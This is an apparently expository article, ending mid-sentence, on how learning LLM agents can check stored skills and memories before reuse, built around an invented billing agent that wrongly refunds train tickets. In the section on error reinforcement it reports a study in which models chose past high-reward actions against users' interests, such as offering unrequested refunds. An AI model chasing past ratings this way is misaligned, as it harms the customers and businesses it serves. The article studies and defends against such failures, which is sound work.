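# Validating Stored Strategies Before Reuse in Learning Agents: Automated Checks, Policy Rules and Human Spot-Checks

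## What a stored strategy is and when it can be checked

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as searching a database or issuing a payment, reads the results and continues until the task ends. Many agents save some of what they learn from a task as a rule, a list of steps or a piece of code in a memory outside the model, then retrieve and apply it when a similar task comes up. The saved item is a stored strategy, which recent papers mostly call a skill. Validating a stored strategy means checking, before reuse, that it is sound, fits the task at hand and stays within the rules the agent works under.

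Storing a strategy changes only the agent's memory, not the model's weights, which were fixed in training. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, argue that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability have come from changes around the model rather than in it. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, describe the drawbacks of the obvious alternatives: a prompt that holds every procedure costs more with each one added, and retraining is too slow to keep up with changes in the tools and office conventions that the procedures depend on.

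A saved strategy is not necessarily a good one. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark, SkillsBench, on which curated skills raised agents' pass rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents generated themselves lowered them by an average of 1.3 points. This is a second-hand report of a single benchmark. The 1.3-point drop is so small that it may well average over a mix of useful and harmful strategies, which a person or an automated check would then have to tell apart.

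### The store-and-reuse cycle

In an invented example, a customer tells a card company's billing agent that a café charged her twice for one lunch. The agent opens her account, finds two charges of the same amount four minutes apart, and asks the café's payment provider, which confirms that the terminal sent the charge twice. The agent refunds the second charge, and the customer thanks it. The record of this task is a trajectory, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) define in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* as the sequence of environment states, observations and actions from the start of a task to its end.

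A language model then reads the trajectory and distils it into a sentence to store in memory: "if two charges have the same merchant and amount within 24 hours, refund the second". Hu and colleagues describe three operations on such a memory. Formation selects what may be useful later, evolution merges the new entry with older ones or drops entries of little use, and retrieval finds entries relevant to the current task. Retrieval usually works by similarity. Software converts the text of the new task and of each entry into lists of numbers, then returns the entries whose numbers are closest to the task's.

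Some weeks later another customer asks for receipts. She has bought two identical train tickets a minute apart, one for herself and one for her daughter. The agent sees two equal charges from one railway, retrieves the rule and refunds the second ticket, although she wanted both. No component malfunctioned, but the distilled rule left out the provider's confirmation, which had made the refund right in the café case. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that an agent can replay a procedure distilled from one success in a situation that the procedure does not fit. If the agent then files the train refund as a success, its memory holds two cases in favour of a bad rule, and the error can grow.

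Formal definitions help locate the fault in the refund rule. Jiang and colleagues define a skill as having an applicability condition, a procedure, a termination condition (which marks when the procedure has finished, successfully or not) and an interface through which the agent calls it. Badhe and colleagues split the applicability condition into an activation condition, which determines when the agent uses the skill, and preconditions, which must hold in the world for the skill to work. In their account of how an agent forms a skill, the new skill initially activates exactly when its preconditions hold. The refund rule falls short of this ideal. It activates when there are two matching charges within 24 hours, but its real precondition, which the stored sentence omits, is that the customer made only one purchase.

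### Forms of strategy and what a check can examine

Hu and colleagues sort stored experience by how far the agent has abstracted it, from raw records of past tasks through written insights and workflows to executable code. The refund strategy could take any of these forms, and the form determines how much a checker can examine.

| Form | The refund strategy in this form | What a check can examine | What remains open |
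|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trajectory | The whole record of the café case | Accuracy of the record; the outcome; the evidence behind each action | Which details of the case mattered |
| Written rule | The one-sentence instruction | Wording; conflicts with policy rules; results when the agent replays other tasks with it | Preconditions that the sentence omits; how the model will read it |
| Workflow | Find the pair of charges, ask the provider, refund, notify the customer | Order of the steps; presence of a required step; the result of each step | Whether the agent will follow every step |
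| Executable code | A function that takes two charges and issues a refund | Syntax; permissions; unit tests; behaviour in a sandbox | Whether the tests include the situations that matter |

Both concrete and abstract forms of stored strategy have drawbacks. Raw trajectories preserve the evidence, including the provider's confirmation, but they are long, and Hu and colleagues note that they burden retrieval and use up the limited text a model can take in at once. Rules and workflows are short and carry over more readily to new tasks, but they only guide the agent's planning. Code can carry out actions directly and is the easiest form to test. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, builds its library from code after a self-verification step.

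*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), a system that creates and revises its own skills, gives a weaker evaluation to text-only skills and to code without generated tests. For these, the evaluator relies on trial runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment where actions have no outside effect), comparison with the trajectory that produced the skill, and feedback during use. Comparison with the source trajectory would do little to test the refund rule, because the rule came from the café case and therefore fits it perfectly.

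Rewriting the rule as code does not fix it either. A function that refunds the second of two matching charges can pass every unit test of that behavior. Passing shows that the code does what its author intended, but the author was wrong about when to issue the refund.

Real skills often mix the forms. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, describes a typical package as a guidance file, such as SKILL.md, containing a workflow and retrieval metadata, sometimes with scripts, reference documents and configuration files. A checker can run the scripts, but the effect of the guidance depends on how a model interprets it in situations that have not yet arisen. Badhe and colleagues therefore rate skills as only partly verifiable before use, whereas an ordinary software tool has a fixed schema for its inputs and outputs.

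### Revision in case-based reasoning

The idea of reusing old solutions to solve new problems is much older than language models. Case-based reasoning grew out of Roger Schank's work on memory and reminding, and Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, gave the field its standard cycle: retrieve the most similar past case, reuse its solution, revise the proposed solution, and retain what is likely to help later. In one of their examples, a physician's patient reminds him of another he treated two weeks earlier. The reminder is useful only if the patients share important symptoms, rather than something irrelevant such as hair colour.

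Revision, the validation step, began with an evaluation. Aamodt and Plaza list three methods: apply the solution in the real world, ask a teacher, or run it in a simulation. CHEF, a program that devised recipes, used simulation. When a recipe failed in its internal model of cooking, CHEF built a causal explanation of the failure, added steps to prevent it, and stored the conditions that led to it so that it could predict the same failure in later plans. A medical treatment may take months to show its effect, so Aamodt and Plaza allowed a system to keep a case before evaluation was complete if it marked the case as non-evaluated.

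Many current agents have the other three steps but lack validation. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on persistent agents by the operations each touches: 269 touch retrieval, 200 touch writing to memory, and 87 touch validation. They call their selection of literature a scoped map, not a census, and a work may touch an operation without doing it well. The imbalance has a technical cause. A store built for search has no separate status for an entry that is present but not yet trusted, so every entry becomes available as soon as the agent writes it.

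Restoring the old step would not be enough, because revision tested a solution to only one problem. The refund was the correct solution to the café problem, and a teacher would have passed it. But the distilled rule covers every pair of matching charges the agent will ever meet, and checking the café case leaves nearly all of them untested. So the timing of a check matters as well as its method.

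### Four points at which to check

An **admission** check happens before a strategy enters the memory the agent draws on. Ding and colleagues describe a governed system that quarantines new entries and moves them to the live memory only after validation. Badhe and colleagues write the same requirement as a constraint, under which the agent looks for the strategy with the highest expected reward among those for which a verification function returns 1. The function varies widely between systems, and their comparison of 19 systems has categories for formal proof, unit tests, an LLM judge, human review and no verification.

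A useful admission check for the refund rule would replay it on past charges, including those of families who bought several tickets. These charges would have to come from ordinary accounts, because a file of complaints about double charging contains few customers who were satisfied with their charges. A billing clerk who read the rule might find the problem sooner by asking how the agent knows that the second charge is a mistake.

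**Retrieval** is the next opportunity to check a strategy, after the agent has found it but before applying it. The checker can now compare the strategy with the actual task, which no admission test could do. Jiang and colleagues note that implementations often compute a graded applicability score and compare it with a threshold. A high score is no protection if it measures resemblance, because the train tickets closely resemble the double-charged lunch. Aamodt and Plaza mention a cruder test that would have worked here, which is to check whether the retrieved solution is the type the new problem calls for. The customer asked for receipts, and the rule produces a refund. If she had asked why there were two charges, the rule would probably have passed that test, and the agent would have needed to consult the railway's order record to find that there were two separate tickets.

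At **execution**, the check applies to the action the strategy is about to produce, rather than to the strategy itself. Badhe and colleagues require that the current context permit every tool a skill declares. This check would miss the train refund, because issuing refunds is the billing agent's job. A more specific policy rule would catch it, such as one that forbids a refund unless the merchant has confirmed an error or the customer has asked for the money back. In *Work Agents*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) observe that programs, people or model judges can verify an agent's work while it runs or afterwards. The timing matters considerably for a payment, because a check that runs first can hold the money.

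**Later review** examines a strategy's past results. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) puts each new skill on probation, makes it active once its reliability passes a threshold after enough uses, and archives it after repeated failures or an explicit rejection by a user. Reliability is a smoothed success rate, (passes + 1) / (trials + 2), so an untried skill starts at one half and a single success raises it only to two thirds. Suppose the refund rule has run 100 times and gone wrong for three travellers. Its score is 98/102, or about 0.96, which would clear most thresholds. If the system counts a refund as a pass whenever the payment goes through, the three errors are counted as passes and the score is 0.99. The formula prevents a strategy from being trusted after only a few trials, but it cannot correct a faulty definition of success. It also combines results for duplicates and deliberate purchases,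 which the refund rule needs to distinguish.

A complaint from the traveller or a clerk's spot-check of refunds would expose the mistake but not repair it. Ding and colleagues distinguish three kinds of repair: reverting an entry in memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect outside the system. Deleting the refund rule is quick, but it may be impossible to reinstate a cancelled ticket by the time anyone notices the mistake. Finding the other affected customers requires a log of which strategy led to each refund. Only 27 of the 435 works address rollback of any kind.

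### False acceptance and false rejection

A check makes a false acceptance when it passes a strategy that does harm, and a false rejection when it blocks one that would have helped. Both errors must be defined for either a whole rule or a single application of it, because an admission check evaluates the whole rule and a reuse check evaluates one application. The distinction matters for the refund rule, which helps in most applications and does harm in a few.

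Suppose that of 100 pairs of matching charges, 90 are accidental duplicates and 10 are deliberate purchases. If the agent admits the rule and checks nothing further, it makes 90 correct refunds and 10 wrong ones. If it rejects the rule, the rule causes no wrong refunds, but the 90 customers who are owed refunds wait while the agent works out their cases from scratch or hands them to a person. The agent could also admit the rule but look for separate order numbers before each refund. Suppose this check stops 9 of the 10 wrong refunds but also blocks 6 of the 90 correct ones, because some faulty terminals issue a new order number with each duplicate. The agent then makes 84 correct refunds promptly and one wrong refund, and 6 customers wait unnecessarily.

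Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does compared with a delay, and a company may find it hard to measure either from its own records. The traveller who loses a ticket will probably complain. But a customer who waits two days for a refund that a blocked rule would have issued in a minute can't know the rule existed, so the company tends not to count false rejections.

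## How unchecked reuse reinforces errors

Suppose the billing agent files the unwanted train refund as a success, because the payment went through and nobody has complained yet. A month later, a man who has bought two identical coach tickets, one of them for his wife, writes to ask about luggage. The agent retrieves the refund rule and the record of the train case, which resembles his case far more than the café lunch does. It then refunds the second ticket. When a language model next reads recent successes to update the memory, it finds two travel bookings that ended in a completed refund and writes the new rule "for travel bookings, refund the second of two identical charges".

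The old rule produced both of the cases that now seem to support the new rule. Only the café case contained evidence from outside the agent, namely the payment provider's confirmation. In this reinforcement loop, the agent retrieves a wrong strategy, acts on it, stores the trajectory, and later uses that trajectory as an example or as material for a new strategy. The loop can occur without an attacker or a malfunction if the success label is wrong in the same way as the strategy.

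Real models follow skewed memories of this kind. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave an agent a set of past actions and the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business. For example, a service agent offered refunds nobody had requested because past refunds had earned high ratings. Because the researchers wrote these memories, the 60% figure measures how readily models follow a biased memory and gives little evidence of how often agents would build one. The researchers report similar results from simulated conversations in which the agent built up its own memory.

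### Storing everything, and storing selectively

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that build their own memory. They ran the agents, mostly on the model GPT-4o-mini, through long sequences of tasks. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records. It worked through 2,392 questions and retrieved four past cases for each. AgentDriver retrieves one past case to plan a car's path for the next three seconds, and succeeds if the average distance from the correct path stays below a set threshold. The CIC-IoT agent retrieves three past cases to classify network traffic as harmless or as one of many kinds of attack.

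Each agent began with 100 or 180 stored cases and followed one of four policies: keep the starting memory fixed, add every finished task, add the tasks that an automatic language-model check approved, or add only those that passed a strict check.

| Policy | EHRAgent: accuracy (records kept) | AgentDriver: success rate (records kept) | CIC-IoT agent: accuracy (records kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
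| Add everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Language-model filter | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Strict filter | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

Adding everything was worse than learning nothing for the first two agents and made almost no difference to the third. The strict filter was best for all three. Xiong and colleagues call it human evaluation, but they simulated the reviewer by comparing each result with the correct answer. On AgentDriver, the filter used the same error threshold that defined success. The last row is therefore a rough upper limit on what human reviewers might achieve by filtering, since reviewers without the correct answers would let some errors through and reject some good work.

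The language-model filter had mixed results. It more than doubled EHRAgent's accuracy compared with adding everything to memory, but AgentDriver performed worse with it than with a fixed memory. Despite EHRAgent's improvement, the filter admitted over 60% of its errors. EHRAgent answered 31.35% of 2,392 questions correctly, or about 750, but the filter admitted about 1,780 new records. Even if these included every correct result, more than 1,000 were wrong. The agent still improved, perhaps because the filter kept out the worst runs.

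Stored errors matter so much because of what Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output too. For EHRAgent, they measured output similarity with a tool for detecting copied code. As memory filled up, agents found closer matches and copied them more closely, which raised success under the strict filter but not under policies that had let errors in. The plots show running averages over the whole task sequence, so they establish that task similarity and output similarity rise together, but they don't isolate the effect of any one record.

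A second comparison comes closer to isolating the harm. For AgentDriver, Xiong and colleagues kept the same retrieved cases but replaced each stored path with the correct one. From the start, the agent performed worse with its own paths than with the correct ones. The gap widened over time under the add-everything policy and the language-model filter. It closed under the strict filter, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths. The researchers also added noise to the initial paths in a fixed memory, and performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks.

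### Tracing one error through memory

In the driving experiment, hundreds of errors entered memory together, whereas Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed errors one at a time in *When Errors Become Memories*. They built 144 simulated conversations of 15 turns and, at the third turn, gave the assistant either a correct answer or one that differed only in a single false statement. They then ran each conversation in four versions, in which the false statement reached the assistant's memory, the user's next question, both or neither. Because the versions were identical before the third turn, differences between them show what the error caused.

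With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, an error that entered by both routes appeared in the assistant's next reply 58 percentage points more often than in the clean version. Twelve turns later, the difference was 4 points. The error lasted longer in memory than in replies, and direct questions could still bring it out after it had disappeared from ordinary conversation. In a repair test, restoring the clean memory removed 70.2% of the remaining effect, restoring the clean conversation removed 27.5%, and restoring both removed 98.3%.

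These errors mostly faded, but the main tests used a memory that the model rewrote after every turn, and most later turns had no reason to repeat the false statement. When Xiao and colleagues stored each exchange as a separate entry, the wrong entry stayed in memory for many turns. The billing agent's memory is more like this second setup, and each new pair of tickets gives the agent a reason to use the bad rule again. The experiment used only small models and tested facts about a user, such as plans and preferences. It showed that an error can spread through memory, but it did not measure how fast a wrong strategy would spread.

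### Why deleting a rule leaves its traces

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes two ways an error can persist. In propagation, the agent retrieves a faulty rule or record and repeats the mistake. In error reproduction, the faulty rule shapes a trajectory, and a model later derives a new rule with the same error from that trajectory. The model can do this without seeing the old rule. The coach and train records would be enough, since they contain the refunds, though they may not mention the rule behind them.

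Deleting a faulty rule does not remove the rules and records it has already helped produce. If a clerk finds and deletes the original refund rule, the travel rule and the train and coach records stay in memory. If she deletes both rules, the model can write a similar one from the records at the next update. Wang and colleagues make this point with set arithmetic, in which removing rules from the store leaves the trajectories unchanged. A thorough clean-up can also remove the derived rules and the records if someone can identify them.

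That condition is hard to meet because much of a typical memory consists of text that the model wrote from other text. In a test with the memory framework mem0, *Forget the Lineage* (2026) counted 967 derived memories from 2,795 conversation turns, and deleting a source message left the memories derived from it in place. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) found that a deletion procedure can reach derived memories when it knows which entries they came from, but the benchmark supplies a complete record of these links by design, and real systems may have lost theirs. Ding and colleagues point out that a system that condenses its history into summaries has already destroyed the links that a later deletion would need to follow. The billing company therefore needs to record which refunds each rule was derived from, as well as which rule led to each refund.

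Wang and colleagues also split the chance that a bad rule reproduces into three factors. The first, q, is the probability that the records chosen for distillation include at least one made while a bad rule was in the agent's context. The second, α, is the probability that distilling such records produces a bad rule, and the third, η, is the probability that this rule then enters memory. The probability that one distillation adds a bad rule with a bad ancestor is therefore qαη. If q is 0.5, α is 0.4 and η is 0.8, the product is 0.16, or about one distillation in six. An admission check lowers η, and keeping suspect records out of the distillation lowers q. The formula describes a single distillation and does not imply that errors must become more numerous.

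The direct evidence that harmful rules produce more harmful rules is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule as harmful if the agent's success rate on held-out tasks was at least five percentage points lower when it retrieved the rule than when it did not. In most of six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often than rules without one, by up to 55 percentage points. But a harmless rule that the agent retrieves mainly for hard tasks would also be flagged, and so would a rule distilled from those same tasks. A rule could be flagged after only three retrievals, and the paper gives no group sizes. Wang and colleagues present the result as an association, which is consistent with harmful rules producing others but does not show that they did.

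*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that old lessons distort new ones. In its experiment, GPT-5.4 received a stream of ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. With ordinary updates, where the model rewrites its stored lessons as it goes, accuracy after 400 steps was 43.2%. When the model could add lessons but not rewrite old ones, accuracy was 50.0%. When it also could not see the old lessons while writing new ones, accuracy was 70.0%. With raw records and no lessons, accuracy was 76.6%.

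Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step, but the influence of earlier lessons seems to matter at least as much. Hiding those lessons added 20 points, while forbidding rewriting added 6.8. However, they made the two changes in a fixed order, and the gains might divide differently in another.

The same experiments show that a loop can begin even when every trajectory is correct. In one test, the model received correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it had already solved without memory. After ten rounds of updates, it solved only 52.6% of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the problem behind the refund rule, where the model drops the conditions under which a lesson applies and the lesson then interferes with similar tasks.

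### Keeping records and discarding guidance

If distilled rules carry errors forward, an agent could keep the records and write its guidance anew for each task. Wang and colleagues built such a design and named it Anti-Persistence. After every task the agent stores the trajectory and its outcome. For a new task it retrieves similar records and uses them in one of four ways:

- it reads the records directly, with no distillation;
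- it extracts patterns of action from successful runs;
- it derives a broader strategy from successful runs;
- it derives warnings from failed runs, with one success for contrast if there is one.

When the task ends, the agent discards any guidance it wrote. Wang and colleagues constructed an example in which the task is to heat an egg and put it on a table. One retrieved failure shows an agent trying to heat a tomato it had not picked up, so the temporary guidance includes a warning to hold an object before heating it.

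The agent learns which of the four options to use from a separate log of past choices. It looks up at most ten similar tasks and gives each option the score r + 0.5√(ln N / n), where r is the option's average reward on those tasks, weighted towards the more similar and recent ones, N is the number of tasks found, and n is the number that used the option. The second term favours options with little evidence. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if the agent made an extra model call to write guidance. The agent makes some choices at random and has separate rules for its first rounds and for tasks with no close match in the log.

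Wang and colleagues tested the design with three models on household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld), running each of the nine combinations of model and environment three times. Each agent went through ten rounds, each with 50 training tasks followed by a test on held-out tasks with memory frozen. Averaged over the nine combinations, Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9% of held-out tasks. An agent that retrieved only distilled rules reached 49.0%. One that retrieved only stored trajectories reached 53.5%, but adding the rules lowered this to 49.3%.

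Those designs differ in several respects, so a narrower comparison is more informative. In four settings, Wang and colleagues had the agent write guidance for the current task and changed only whether it then discarded the guidance or stored it for later. Discarding the guidance led to a higher success rate in all four. With Llama-4-Scout, it raised success from 26.7% to 54.7% on ALFWorld and from 34.0% to 46.3% on WebShop. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, success rose from 92.7% to 96.0% and from 47.3% to 54.0%. Storing guidance therefore did harm in these settings, but the agent may not have been repeating stored errors, which is only one possible reason. The stored guidance may also have been sound but irrelevant to the task for which the agent retrieved it, or it may have crowded out more useful records.

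Anti-Persistence made the fewest model calls on average, even though it writes guidance repeatedly. The margin was small: about 9.3 calls per task, against 9.5 for both trajectory memory and the combined memory and 10.2 for stored rules. It made the fewest calls of the four in only one of the nine combinations. A low count may also mean that the agent gave up early. This seems to have happened on ScienceWorld with Llama-4-Scout, where the combined memory used 1.15 calls per task and succeeded on 7.2% of tasks. Call counts also leave out the length of each call, and raw trajectories are long.

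Checking rules before storing them can improve an agent that relies on stored rules, but the approved rules can still hurt an agent with a better alternative. In a test on WebShop, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assess each new skill before it entered memory. The filter raised the rule-storing agent's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. When they added the approved skills to Anti-Persistence, however, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. The test covered one model and one benchmark, and the paper gives no results for separate runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

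In a small test on 30 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% of the tasks with no skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with skills that contained a wrong step. Compared with having no skills, it completed about five more tasks with the correct skills and about one fewer with the wrong ones. An agent that discards all its guidance loses the benefit of the correct skills and has to work out those procedures again each time.

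Zhang and colleagues also found that raw records were hard to outperform, but keeping them does not remove the need for a check. Anti-Persistence depends on knowing which trajectories succeeded. Two of its four methods use only successes and one uses mainly failures, and in Wang and colleagues' benchmarks the environment determines whether a trajectory succeeded. The billing agent has no such environment. If it marks the train refund as a success, temporary guidance written from that record will recommend the same mistake, and discarding the guidance afterwards will not help the customer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that temporary guidance can affect stored trajectories and, through them, later guidance.

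### A simple model of the loop

A small calculation shows how far a check can hold the loop back. Let x be the share of wrong records in memory. Suppose the agent errs on 90% of tasks when it retrieves a wrong record and on 10% when it retrieves a right one. Its overall error rate is then

e = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x).

A check admits a share f of the wrong results and a share t of the right ones. If the admitted results make up the next memory, its wrong share is

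next x = fe / (fe + t(1 − e)).

The model is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from any of the experiments. It assumes that the agent retrieves one random record for each task, that all tasks are equally hard, that each result is either right or wrong, and that each round's results replace the old memory. If old records stay, the memory approaches the same level more slowly.

With no check, f and t are both 1 and the next x equals e. An agent that starts with a perfect memory errs 10% of the time, so 10% of its next memory is wrong. Its error rate then rises to 18%, then to about 24%, and continues to rise more slowly until it levels off at 50%, where new records are wrong as often as stored ones. It levels off because the agent sometimes errs with a right record and sometimes succeeds despite a wrong one.

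If the check admits 20% of wrong results and 95% of right ones, the wrong share of memory settles near 3% and the error rate near 12%, close to the 10% error rate the agent would have with a perfect memory. A much weaker check still helps. If it admits 63% of wrong results (f = 0.63), roughly the lowest value consistent with the EHRAgent figures, and all right ones (t = 1), the wrong share settles at 15% and the error rate at 22%.

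Only the ratio of f to t affects these levels. A check that admits 10% of wrong results and 47.5% of right ones leads to the same 3% as the check that admits 20% and 95%, although it rejects more than half of the right results and fills the memory half as fast. In this model, false acceptances relative to correct ones determine how much of the memory is wrong, while false rejections mostly determine how long the agent takes to learn.

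The assumption that retrieval is random is the least realistic, because agents retrieve by similarity. Errors therefore concentrate in the kinds of task where they are most likely to recur. A billing memory could be 3% wrong overall but almost entirely wrong about pairs of tickets, and a traveller's chance of a bad refund on a pair depends on the error rate for pairs.

### When the checker shares the agent's mistakes

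The calculation above also assumes that the check catches every kind of error equally well, which is doubtful when the checker is the same model as the agent or a similar one. In the train record, the judge sees two equal charges a minute apart, a stored rule that calls for a refund, and a completed payment. If it accepts the rule, as the agent did, it will approve the refund. It may still catch a slip such as a refund of the wrong amount.

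The model can represent this by admitting the two kinds of error at different rates. Suppose the check still admits 20% of the errors the agent makes when using a correct record, but 95% of those it makes by following a wrong one, the same rate as for correct results. The share of wrong records in memory now settles at 31%, and the error rate at 35%.

| Check | Wrong results admitted | Right results admitted | Wrong share of memory | Error rate |
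|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Leaky | 63% | 100% | 15% | 22% |
| Independent of the agent | 20% | 95% | 3% | 12% |
| Shares the agent's mistakes | 20% of new errors, 95% of inherited ones | 95% | 31% | 35% |

The last two checks would look the same in a short trial. If the starting memory is perfect, there are no inherited errors, so both checks admit 20% of wrong results and the memory is 2.3% wrong after one round. After ten rounds, the wrong share is still near 3% with the independent check but has risen to about 18% with the other. By the time that share levels off, the second check admits about 80% of all errors, though a single measurement on a fresh agent would have put the figure at 20%.

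Several experiments suggest that shared mistakes are common. The EHRAgent filter that admitted more than 1,000 wrong records was the agent's own signal that it considered the task finished. *MemDoctor* (2026), a study of memory in agents that handle images and text, planted wrong values in memory and found that the agent cited the altered record in 97% of its wrong answers. Without feedback, the model checking for faults found none in two thirds of these cases. Even with feedback, it mostly attributed the error to the answering step, because the cited record appeared to support the answer. Asking a model several times may not help either, since *KEEPER* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same errors recurring across independent samples from language models.

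A poor evaluator does further damage if it decides which records to delete. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deletes a record after at least five retrievals if the tasks that used it scored badly on average. With the strict evaluator, the rule raised EHRAgent's accuracy from about 39% to 43% and the CIC-IoT agent's from 63% to 68%. With the language-model evaluator, the CIC-IoT agent's accuracy fell from 61% to 53%. Xiong and colleagues attribute such losses to the evaluator's limited knowledge of the task, which led it to misjudge results and sometimes delete useful records.

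Evidence that the agent did not produce can expose an error that both the agent and the checker accept. In the *MemDoctor* experiments, a wrong stored value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when memory held nothing else on the question, but by only 10 points when other records or the original images still supported the right answer. For the train tickets, the railway's order record would provide such evidence.

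## Checking that a strategy fits the task at hand

A reuse check is meant to establish whether a strategy applies to the current task, that is, whether the conditions it depends on hold. The check can use facts that did not exist when the agent stored the strategy, such as the railway's record of this customer's order.

Similarity search cannot establish that a stored strategy fits the task at hand. Suppose two customers send the same message asking for receipts, and each has two equal charges from one railway, a minute apart. One bought two tickets, while the other bought one ticket from a machine that charged her card twice. Because the text of the two tasks is identical, the search software converts both into the same numbers and gives a stored refund rule the same score for both. A better search model or a stricter threshold would not help, because the difference between the customers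 is in the railway's records, not in the text.

*Analytic Concept-Centric Memory for Agentic Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes the same problem in robots, where an agent retrieves memories that are relevant in meaning but don't apply to the physical situation. For example, a stored procedure for opening a microwave door closely matches the task of heating a bowl of soup, but it is no use if the door is already open.

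### Initiation sets and preconditions

The idea of specifying where a reusable behaviour may start is older than language-model agents. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out the options framework in 1999 for reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. An option consists of an initiation set (the states in which it may begin), a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and a condition for stopping. For a robot in a building, the option "leave by the door" might have every position inside the room as its initiation set. *When Not to Imitate* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects the applicability conditions of agents' skills to this framework and to later work on planning by George Konidaris and colleagues.

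In a small simulated world, the program knows its exact state and can look up whether the state belongs to the initiation set. A language-model agent knows only what its messages, tools and records contain, and its conditions are usually sentences. The robot-memory study writes the check as

applicable if pre(u) ⊆ state,

where pre(u) is the set of facts that skill u requires and state is the set of facts recorded about the scene. The formula has two consequences that matter for any agent. If a required fact is true but missing from the record, the skill fails the check. And if nobody wrote down a requirement, the check cannot enforce it. A skill with no stated preconditions passes everywhere, because the empty set is a subset of every set. The train tickets meet every condition that the refund rule states.

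Some systems require every skill to state its preconditions. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) gives each skill a contract that lists its preconditions, its operation, its output, a validator for that output and its known failure modes. The planner considers a skill only if it is relevant enough and the current state satisfies its preconditions.

### A reuse check as an algorithm

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ShardMemo*, set out a complete reuse check for skills that call outside tools:

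1. Discard every skill outside the request's scope, such as one that needs a tool the request has no permission to use.
2. Keep only the latest version of each remaining skill.
3. Rank these skills by similarity to the request and keep the top few (three in the experiments).
4. Reorder the few by past reliability, using similarity to break ties.
5. Take the first skill and fill in its slots, which are blanks for values such as a name or an account number. If a value is missing, move to the next skill.
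6. Check the skill's preconditions with those values. If one fails, move to the next skill.
7. Execute the skill and validate the result. If the result is good, return it, and otherwise move to the next skill.
8. If no skill succeeds, fall back to searching ordinary stored records, with the full search budget still available.

Filtering by scope comes before ranking so that forbidden skills cannot take up places among the top three. The precondition check must come after slot filling, because the agent cannot evaluate a condition such as "the customer made only one purchase" until it has identified the customer and the relevant charges.

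In one test, the task was to find the contact details of a customs agency in New Caledonia. The system retrieved a lookup skill with a similarity of 0.91, filled in the agency's identifier from a directory and got the right answer, which saved two steps. To illustrate the fallback, Zhao and colleagues constructed a request for freight forwarders in Wallis and Futuna. No skill scored above 0.34, and the threshold was 0.5, so the system searched its records instead. It found the tool's specification, which covers only New Caledonia, and correctly reported that the tool could not answer. The similarity threshold caught this mismatch without the precondition check, but the train tickets would easily pass such a threshold.

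On ToolBench, a benchmark of tasks that call real web services, 97% of the skills in the top three were valid for the task, compared with 88% for plain similarity search. Reusing a valid skill saved an average of 2.01 steps on tasks of about four steps, compared with 1.79 for similarity search. These results support the retrieval steps more than the precondition check, because the 97% was measured after step 3, before any precondition check. The average for saved steps includes only tasks with a valid skill, and skills that add steps are counted as saving zero. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of removing individual components only in the part of the memory that answers questions about conversations.

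The algorithm is also safer for looking things up than for changing them. If a lookup skill returns a bad result at step 7, the agent can try the next skill and loses only time. But when the billing agent discovers at step 7 that it should not have refunded a ticket, the ticket is already cancelled before the next skill starts. For actions that change things, step 6 therefore has to catch most mistakes.

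### Recording when not to use a strategy

A strategy distilled from a success describes what worked, so it seldom covers when it would fail. Lin and colleagues argue that such strategies can make an agent more likely to choose the wrong tool, which they call the skill imitation trap. To measure this, they compared the scores that a model assigns to possible next words just before it names a tool. They took the highest score for a similar but wrong tool and subtracted the highest score for the right tool or for not acting. This margin is positive when the model favours the wrong tool.

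On tasks where a similar-looking skill did not apply, the margin was 7.31 when the model had no memory, 10.71 when it received two procedures distilled from successes, and 2.26 when it received two skills from Lin and colleagues' own system, Boundary-Aware Skill Memory (BASM).

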